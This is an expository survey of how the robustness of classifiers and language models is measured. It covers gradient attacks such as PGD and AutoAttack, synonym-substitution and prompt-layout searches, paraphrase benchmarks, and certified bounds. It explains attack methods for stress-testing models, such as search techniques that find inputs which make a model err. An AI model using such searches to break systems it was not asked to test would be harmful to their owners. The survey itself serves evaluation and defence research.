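$$\text{share proved safe}\;\le\;\text{worst-case accuracy}\;\le\;\text{share with no failure found}$$

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives both bounds for one classifier of handwritten digits when each pixel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search found no failure on 93.96% of the 10,000 test images, and the classifier came with a proof that no failure existed for 93.32%. Only 64 images were left undecided.

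### Following the gradient

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so a search can change those numbers slightly and measure whether the model has moved closer to a mistake. Testers usually let S(x) contain every image in which each number is within a limit ε of the corresponding number in the original. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

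The search also needs a loss L(x′, y), which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows for each number in the image whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets it out, repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

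The sign is +1 or −1 for each number in the image, and α is the size of the step. The projection Π returns any number that has passed the limit to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. If raising the pixel keeps raising the loss, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. (The method raises the loss, but its name says "descent" because this is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.)

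Following the gradient works far better than adding random noise because thousands of tiny changes all push the model's output in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus 0.02 and adds the results to get a score. Changing every number by 8/255 in the most damaging direction moves the score by 1.93. Randomly raising or lowering each number by the same amount typically moves the score by about 0.035, because most of the changes cancel out.

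The fast gradient sign method is older and needs less computation. It takes a single step of size ε, so it misses failures when the gradient changes direction along the way.

### Why weak searches made defences look sound

Developers who want to show that a classifier is robust usually attack it themselves and publish the accuracy that remains. If the attack is weak, the published figure is too high.

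PGD can be weak for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's robustness. Croce and Hein traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, called cross-entropy. If zᵢ is the model's score for class i and pᵢ the probability it assigns to that class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole expression is close to zero. A computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident, for example by multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000, which leaves every classification the same but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were almost all zero and divided its scores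 by a constant. PGD then found many failures that it had missed.

They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

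Some defences hide the gradient more thoroughly, for example by adding random noise inside the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. It also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, and it became common to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list doesn't cover every case and so can't be a conclusive test.

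The alternative is an adaptive attack, which a tester designs for one particular defence. Designing one is slow, and the attack can still fail to break a weak defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

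### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines four searches. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other the DLR loss. Both start with a large step and halve it if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving it, they continue from the best image found so far. The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient. The model fails on an image if any of the four searches finds an error.

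The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 defences. Each figure is the percentage of images that the classifier still gets right.

| | Adversarial training | Neural level sets | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.1 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 40.0 |
| PGD, DLR loss | 44.3 | 41.2 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
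| All four combined | 44.0 | 40.2 | 18.5 |
| Developers' own figure | 47.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |

PGD with cross-entropy found almost no failures in the second defence, and FAB found none in the third. Either search, used alone on that defence, would have made a weak classifier look robust. The combined score is lower than the lowest score from any single search because different searches miss failures on different images, just as strict accuracy is usually lower than accuracy on the worst template.

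For 48 of 49 classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had published. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them and more than 30 points lower for eight. The developers of the remaining classifier had run PGD from 180 starting points, and their figure differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. On its main CIFAR-10 list, an ordinary classifier gets 94.78% of the original images right and 0.00% of the attacked images. Almost all the leading entries use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. The 2017 version of this method scores 44.04%. The top entry in late 2020 scored 65.87%, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached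 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

In the most recent count, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best of the 98 robust classifiers on that list scored 75.28%, and none dated from after 2024. The same classifier got 93.6% of the original images right, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier not trained for robustness. On average, robust classifiers on the list were 7.6 points less accurate on original images than ordinary ones of the same or similar design. For more than half of the robust classifiers, Bunzel used a related design for the comparison because no figure existed for the exact one.

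These scores are still upper bounds. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) used a program to assemble stronger combinations of attacks and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The new attacks found more failures than the best earlier evaluation in 29 of these defences.

A perfect score may also be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best classifier and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer matched their original labels. Their projections of performance from model size and amount of training data also levelled off near 90%. The study of human judgements was small, but it suggests that the current 75% should be compared with a ceiling of about 90%. Reaching that ceiling with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,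 which they estimated would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

### Replacing words one at a time

PGD doesn't work directly on text. A language model converts each word into a vector, so the gradient exists, but a small step away from the vector for "good" leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

Attacks on text therefore try actual replacements. *Greedy word substitution*, the method behind TextFooler, first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. Starting with the word whose deletion caused the largest fall, it then tries every synonym on a list for each word and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. It stops when the model's answer changes or there are no words left to try.

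Suppose a classifier gives "a gripping and clever film" a 90% chance of being positive. Deleting "gripping" lowers this to 70% and deleting "clever" lowers it to 80%, so the search starts with "gripping". Replacing it with "absorbing" lowers the chance to 75% and "tense" lowers it to 62%, so the search keeps "tense". It then replaces "clever" with "smart", which gives 55%, and with "sly", which gives 46%. The classifier now labels the review negative, so the search has found a failure.

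But "sly" may not be a fair synonym for "clever" here. Any search that keeps the replacements that lower the probability most will favour ones that change the meaning, so human checks are even more important after a search than after ordinary paraphrasing.

Greedy search takes far less work than testing every version of a text. A text of 20 words with five synonyms each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The greedy method needs at most 121 runs of the model: one for the original, 20 for the deletions and 100 for the replacements. But it can miss two replacements that do little harm separately and cause an error together, because it discards one of them if another option does more harm at that point. GeneticAttack reduces this problem by keeping many altered texts at once and combining parts of them, which takes more runs.

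Both methods need the probability of the correct answer. If a company's service returns only the model's reply, the tester has to estimate that probability from repeated runs, which multiplies the number of runs the test needs.

A paraphrase can differ from the original in every word, so a search over synonyms won't reach most paraphrases. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers generally choose paraphrases to preserve meaning and add variety, rather than to expose errors. They tried to search for wordings that expose errors by training a paraphrasing model to cause them. This kind of search has no list of permitted replacements, so it relies entirely on a judge to decide which paraphrases are valid.

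### FormatSpread

A prompt's layout is a smaller and safer space to search. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that looks for the best and worst layouts for a task.

The tool first uses a grammar to define which layouts are allowed. The basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a gap for the text. The tool can put the descriptor in capitals or lower case and change the separator. It can also change what stands between two fields, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars. For lists, it can switch between letters, numbers and Roman numerals, and between round and square brackets.

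Two layouts count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. If the original uses one separator throughout, all its occurrences must change together. Other rules exclude odd combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields share a line. Sclar and colleagues wrote the grammar by hand and confirmed that it could produce the layouts of more than 100 existing tasks.

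Testing every layout on every question would take too much compute, since 320 layouts and 2,500 questions would require 800,000 runs. FormatSpread treats the choice of which layout to test as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Each layout is a machine, and one pull tests it on a small batch of new questions.

To choose the next layout, the program uses *Thompson sampling*. It describes what it knows about each layout's accuracy with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results come in. After S correct answers out of N, the distribution is

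$$\text{Beta}(\alpha+S,\;\beta+N-S)$$

where α and β express the tester's expectations before any results. The program draws one random value from each layout's distribution, tests the layout with the highest value and updates its curve. If one layout has 16 correct answers out of 20 and another has 11, the first will usually win the draw. The second will sometimes win, so it gets another chance in case its first 20 questions were unusually hard for it. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout. The other half goes to finding the worst, for which the program tests the layout with the lowest value in each draw.

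In the example with 800,000 possible runs, this method estimated the difference between the best and worst layouts to within two points using 5% of the runs. In a comparison limited to 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true difference, and dividing the runs equally came within four. Another bandit method, which favours layouts with the highest plausible accuracy, was off by 11 points, so an adaptive search can be less accurate than dividing the runs equally.

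The difference between the best and worst accuracy is the *spread*. Sclar and colleagues measured it on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. With only ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In one task, the model had to classify stereotypes by whether they concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so with the colons the model was probably favouring one wrong option.

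A larger search found larger spreads. With 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but the two models are hard to compare because they were scored differently.

All these figures describe whole tasks, because the spread is the difference in average accuracy between two columns in the grid of results. If accuracy falls by 76 points, the model's result must have changed on at least 76% of the questions, since that drop is the share of answers lost minus the share gained. This doesn't mean that a particular question has a 76% chance of changing. When the spread is small, many results may still have changed, because gains and losses can cancel out.

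Sampling layouts from the whole space is a more sensible way to search than starting from a bad layout and changing it in small steps, as PGD does with images. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three layouts, each one small change away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This happened in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the one third expected if the three accuracies were in random order. The effect of one change was therefore no guide to the effect of the next.

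The layouts that worked badly also differed between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one layout, a second layout put the other model ahead by at least two points 14.1% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A benchmark that uses one fixed layout can therefore rank two models in an order that another reasonable layout would reverse.

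### RobustAlpacaEval

FormatSpread changes the template around the questions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead reworded the requests themselves and scored each request across all its wordings. Its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, uses a condensed set of about 100 varied requests to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, which people checked and corrected, giving eleven wordings per request.

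The requests have no single correct answer, so Cao and colleagues used a win rate. A version of GPT-4 compared the tested model's reply with one that the same version of GPT-4 had written, and estimated the chance that the tested model's reply was better. A score of 50% means the two replies were rated equally good. The researchers found the best and worst scores for each request and averaged each over all requests. The average worst score is similar to strict accuracy, but it uses a graded score for each request instead of marking it right or wrong.

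| | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61% | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48% | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23% | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57% | 31.04% | 8.73% | 62.38% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46% | 19.96% | 5.44% | 39.88% |

Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on the best and worst wordings of each request differ by 45.48 points. The judge rated it slightly better than GPT-4 on the best wordings, but it almost always lost on the worst. Gemma, a small Google model, had an even larger gap of 53.65 points.

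Chance probably accounts for part of these gaps. The best and worst of eleven noisy scores would differ even if wording had no effect. If chance alone gave a request's scores a standard deviation of five points, the best and worst would differ by about 16 points on average. Testing one wording eleven times would show how much of the gap to subtract as chance.

Cao and colleagues tested whether eleven wordings were enough by computing Llama-2-70B-chat's scores for smaller sets. The model's average worst score was 29.18% with one wording, 13.95% with five, 9.93% with ten and 9.38% with eleven. They concluded that the score was levelling off, but the eleventh wording still lowered it by about half a point, so 9.38% is an upper bound on the model's true worst score.

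They also concluded that larger models were no more robust, but their results suggest that the largest Llama model was somewhat more robust than the two smaller ones, though far from reliable. They based their conclusion on the standard deviation across wordings, which was 13.3 points for the smallest model, 16.3 for the middle one and 15.6 for the largest. A model that nearly always loses has little room to vary, so the standard deviation needs to be compared with the average score. It was 68% of the average for both smaller models and 53% for the largest, whose worst score was also the highest of the three.

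### Trying to predict the worst wording

If bad wordings had something in common, a tester could find them without running the model on every wording. Cao and colleagues first checked whether different models do worst on the same wording. All three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of the requests, and both Gemma models for 13%. Picking wordings at random would give 0.8% and 9%, so the overlap was only slightly above chance.

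They also compared the complete rankings of the eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.443 for the Llama models, 0.548 for the Gemma models and 0.238 for all seven models in the study. Cao and colleagues describe the agreement within each family as moderate, but W depends on how many rankings there are. For m random rankings, its expected value is 1/m, or 0.33 for three models, 0.50 for two and 0.14 for seven. The average correlation r between two models' rankings allows for this:

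$$r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

It is 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11 for all seven. The models therefore agreed even less about which wordings were bad than the published description suggests, which strengthens the researchers' case that no wording is bad for every model.

Next they looked for signs within a single model:

- Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. Earlier research had found that models do better on prompts with low perplexity. Here the correlation was weak or absent for about 45% of the requests, and among the Llama models it was positive about as often as negative.
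- A related measure, based on the least expected words in the prompt, had a weak correlation with performance that was not statistically significant.
- The researchers trained a small network to predict the better of two wordings from the model's internal numbers. Its accuracy was close to 50%, the rate for guessing.
- They asked each model which of two wordings would help it give a better reply. Given the best and worst wordings of a request, ChatGPT chose correctly 51.00% of the time and Llama-2-70B-chat 58.92%.

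For the models studied, the only dependable way to find the worst of a set of wordings was to try them all. The failed predictions don't prove that prediction is impossible, because the network had only about 100 requests to learn from and some of the differences between wordings may have been due to chance.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. But the newer GPT-4.1 still had a wide gap between strict and best-case accuracy in Faghih and colleagues' 2026 study, which covers different tasks.

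### Remedies tested on RobustAlpacaEval

Cao and colleagues tried three ways to raise the worst score of the Llama models. The first let the model rewrite each prompt as it preferred, but this lowered scores. The average score of Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 29.18% to 15.65%, and its worst score fell from 9.38% to 1.02%.

The second was a form of voting. At each step of the reply, the software computes the probability of every possible next token under all eleven wordings and averages them:

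$$P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

X is the set of wordings and y₍<t₎ is the reply so far. The model writes one reply for the whole set, so the best, worst and average scores are the same. For Llama-2-70B-chat, that score was 31.36%, well above its old worst score and slightly above its old average. For the 13B model, it was 17.26%, above the old worst score of 4.83% but below the old average of 23.97%.

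Some of this gain comes from the design of the experiment. Every wording led to the same reply because the software already had the full set of eleven. In practice, a system would receive one wording and have to write the others itself. Different initial wordings would produce different sets, and a badly worded request might lead to bad paraphrases. Voting also multiplies computation by roughly the number of wordings.

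The third remedy was to train the model on its own replies so that it would reply similarly to different wordings. It made the scores slightly less variable but lowered the average for all three models. The worst score rose by 1.16 points for the 13B model and fell for the other two.

### Proving that no version fails

The simplest way to prove that no version fails is to test every version in the perturbation set, which is practical for the 24 orders of four answer options. But eight options have 40,320 orders, and a short text can have quadrillions of versions when each word has a list of synonyms.

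For larger sets, *interval bounds* can sometimes cover every version in one calculation. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied this method to text. For each word, the program takes the vectors of all its permitted synonyms and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then computes the range of values that each later part of the network could produce. For a weighted sum with weights wⱼ and inputs between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest possible result is

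$$\sum_{w_j>0}w_j l_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_j u_j$$

The highest possible result uses the opposite ends of the intervals. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no combination of synonyms can change the answer.

Suppose the vectors for "good", "fine" and "great" are (0.8, 0.3), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6), and the classifier's score is twice the first number minus the second. A score above zero counts as positive. The three words score 1.3, 0.9 and 1.2. The interval for the first number is 0.5 to 0.9 and the interval for the second is 0.1 to 0.6, so the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is above zero, so the proof succeeds.

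The true minimum was 0.9. The bound of 0.4 is lower because it combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "great", but no word has both. If the classifier had required a score above 0.5, the proof would have failed even though every version would have passed. Such errors tend to grow from one layer of a network to the next, so a large model may be robust but have bounds too wide to prove it. Jia and colleagues addressed this by training classifiers to have narrow bounds. This is much harder for a large general-purpose language model, which writes long replies instead of choosing among a few labels and which nobody would want to retrain for one list of synonyms.

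A proof also covers only the input changes that its author can specify exactly. A synonym list or a limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to write down, but no one has a list of all the ways to ask a question.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing*, in the form that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, needs no access to the network's internals. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often.

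Let p be the chance that a noisy copy gets the leading label. A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The leading label therefore can't suddenly become rare. If the image moves by a distance d, the chance of that label is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label keeps its majority while this value is above one half, so the vote can't change within the radius

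$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the *binary bound*, which treats all other labels as a single alternative. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If the input moved by 0.5, the label would still have at least a 90.8% chance.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover turning one black pixel white, which changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.73. It also doesn't cover changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the RobustBench limit of 8/255, a distance of 1.74. More noise increases σ but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

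Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. Raising the radius to 1.91 takes 100,000 copies with the same label. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier's answer on a single image. The winning label can be incorrect even when the guarantee holds, so testers count an image only if that label is correct.

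According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the radii from smoothing are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and the method takes a great deal of computation. Adversarial training does better against actual attacks but comes with no proof. According to the same paper, no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness and the ability to work on large models.

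Smoothing can also use random synonyms instead of random noise. In the simplest case, the synonyms form separate groups, and the software replaces each word with a random member of its group. If "buy" and "purchase" are in the same group, they lead to the same distribution of altered texts, so swapping them can affect the vote only through sampling error. Real synonyms don't form separate groups, because a word like "suspect" has different synonyms in different sentences.

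### Statistical guarantees for language models

Some recent research on language models aims for a guarantee about random changes to a prompt, which is easier to establish than one about the worst change. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. It finds that these changes can shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction as well as scatter them. Correcting for that shift recovers much of the performance lost to the changes, without retraining the model.

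The paper also provides certificates based on how far the model is from changing its decision. Some apply to a single example and others to a population of examples, and the correction increases the share of examples that qualify. Such certificates cover only the random changes the tester has defined, so they can't rule out a rare wording that fails, and they don't hold when someone searches for one. The paper leaves long replies to future work.

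*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) instead separates the effect of changing a prompt from run-to-run variation. It collects many replies before and after the change and tests whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. In one experiment, the researchers told models to play different roles and measured how far their replies shifted. Smaller models gave more variable answers, and the researchers concluded that these models are less robust.

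A significant difference in this test isn't necessarily a failure, since two differently phrased replies can both be correct. Like other measures of consistency, the test also misses errors that are equally common under both wordings. When it finds no difference, the sample may have been too small to detect one, so the result doesn't prove robustness even to the one change the tester tried.

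## What tests of question answering and reasoning have found

When researchers paraphrase the questions in a benchmark, a model's average accuracy usually moves by a few points, but its results on many individual questions change. The most detailed evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 language models on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (hard factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems). The strongest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation of models.

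### Paraphrased questions

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. Each request included either a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive. A program discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that the two questions entailed each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

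Testing 13 models on four benchmarks gave 52 comparisons. In 42 of them, average accuracy over the paraphrases was within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was a 7.3-point fall. Results on individual questions were less steady. The mismatch rate, the share of questions whose original result differs from the most common result, reached 23.3% for the smallest model on MATH-500. The same model had conflicting results on almost 48% of the GSM8K problems. Faghih and colleagues report this as the study's highest share, but combining their separate figures for problems the model first got right and those it first got wrong gives about 65%, so the published maximum may be too low.

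GPT-4.1's results, in percent, were:

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over versions | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 84.6 or 88.1 |
| Best-case accuracy | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Loss rate | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
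| Gain rate | 7.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 |

Two cells each hold two figures because the published tables disagree. For GSM8K, the majority-vote result is another reason to prefer the lower figure. GPT-4.1 got 93.6% of the problems right by majority vote. If it had also got 87.2% right in every version, its average accuracy would have been at least about 90.4%, since a majority means at least half of the versions, but the published average is 89.7%.

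On SimpleQA, paraphrasing the questions lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point, but GPT-4.1 failed at least one paraphrase of about 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. By majority vote, 4.3% of all questions changed from correct to not correct, and 4.4% changed the other way. On the other questions whose results changed, the model switched between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

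A common explanation of paraphrase failures is that models have seen the benchmark during training and memorised its wording. This would explain why models lose correct answers when the wording changes, but not why they gain about as many. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the full explanation. It may still be part of the explanation on GSM8K, where average accuracy fell for all 13 models.

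But the fall on GSM8K may be due to paraphrases that changed the correct answer. Four Qwen-3 models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, each answered 95% to 96% of the original problems correctly when they reasoned at length, and each averaged about 91% over the paraphrases. The loss was almost the same across this eightfold range of sizes, as one would expect if roughly 5% of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer. People also disagreed with the automatic check more often on GSM8K than on any other benchmark, at 7.6% of pairs. With an average of 8.4 paraphrases per problem, a 5% error rate would put at least one faulty paraphrase into about 35% of the sets if the errors were independent. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 70% on GSM8K may therefore reflect faulty paraphrases more than mistakes by the model.

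A second round of filtering supports this suspicion. When the researchers kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, human agreement rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for GPT-3.5 (12.7% to 12.8%) and rose slightly for the smallest Qwen-3. Faghih and colleagues take their results as confirmed because the general pattern persisted. That is fair for the weaker models, but the filtering removed a third to a half of the strong models' apparent instability.

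The factual benchmarks give firmer evidence of a real effect. People agreed with the check on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The mismatch rate also depends on the majority result, so one bad paraphrase seldom affects it. Some of the flips may still come from run-to-run variation.

### Model size and written-out reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, both when the model answered directly and when it first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. The table gives the mismatch rate for three of these sizes, with the direct answer first and the reasoned answer second.

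| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

Larger models were more robust in mathematics, and reasoning helped at each of these sizes. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised the largest model's strict accuracy by 25.7 points, from 44.1% to 69.8%, and its original accuracy by 16.6 points, from 65.2% to 81.8%. The two modes covered somewhat different sets of questions (388 and 275), but that is unlikely to explain so large a gain in strict accuracy.

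SimpleQA is the exception: reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six Qwen-3 sizes. Without reasoning, the smallest model looked more consistent than the largest because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. With reasoning, it attempted more questions, got nearly all of those wrong, and sometimes attempted a question in one wording but declined it in another. Reasoning can correct arithmetic errors, but it can't supply facts a model never learned, and none of the Qwen-3 models answered more than 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording.

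### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both the words and their order. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, made these changes separately. To change the words, they had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters replace words throughout a question with synonyms. To change the order, they used a program that analysed the grammar of each sentence and chose a transformation that applied to it, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The Llama model then carried out the transformation, keeping the original words.

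One study tested 23 models on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. In SQuAD, the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage. AMEGA consists of clinical cases, each worth up to 50 points for answers that follow medical guidelines.

| Average loss | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
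| SQuAD, word overlap with the reference (F1) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA, out of 50 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Kostić and colleagues infer that models rely more on particular words than on grammar. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the synonym version rewrites much of a question and its answer options, while the grammar version rearranges only the main clause of a sentence, and only if one of the rules applies. In the paper's MMLU example, the grammar version keeps the original wording of the options. A fair comparison would change the same amount of text in both versions.

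The same example raises doubts about the synonyms. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", which is still the correct option, but a student who knew the theory by name might hesitate. The paper describes no human check of the rewrites. Nearly all the stronger models lost 8 to 10 points, whichever company made them, which could reflect flaws in the rewritten questions as well as a weakness the models share.

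Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models were less robust on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the loss from synonyms, but small models had fewer points to lose. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, started at 13.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its score hardly changed. One way to adjust for this is to divide each model's loss by the points it originally scored above 25%. By that measure, Qwen3-4B lost 24% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 16%. Llama models lost 21% at 8 billion parameters and 17% at 70 billion, while Google's Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion all lost 18% or 19%. Size therefore seems to help a little or not at all, and the MMLU results are not good evidence that it hurts. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less even without this adjustment.

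The rewrites also changed the models' rankings. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the structure was changed. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle. They compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, and found values from 0.87 to 0.99. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that changed places is (1 − τ)/2, which is at most 6.5%, or about 16 of the 253 pairs. The broad order therefore survived, but a buyer has reason to be cautious when choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

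All these figures are averages over a benchmark, so they give only a lower limit on the share of results that flipped.

### School mathematics and typing errors

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues' *GSM-Symbolic* turned math problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied widely across the resulting sets, especially when the numbers changed. Adding a clause irrelevant to the answer could also lower scores. The added clauses test instance-wise robustness, but the new numbers do not, because they change the correct answer.

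Later models have done better on school mathematics. GPT-4.1's majority result on GSM8K was within half a percentage point of its original accuracy, and GPT-5's results rarely flipped in the *FLUKE* tests, except under negation.

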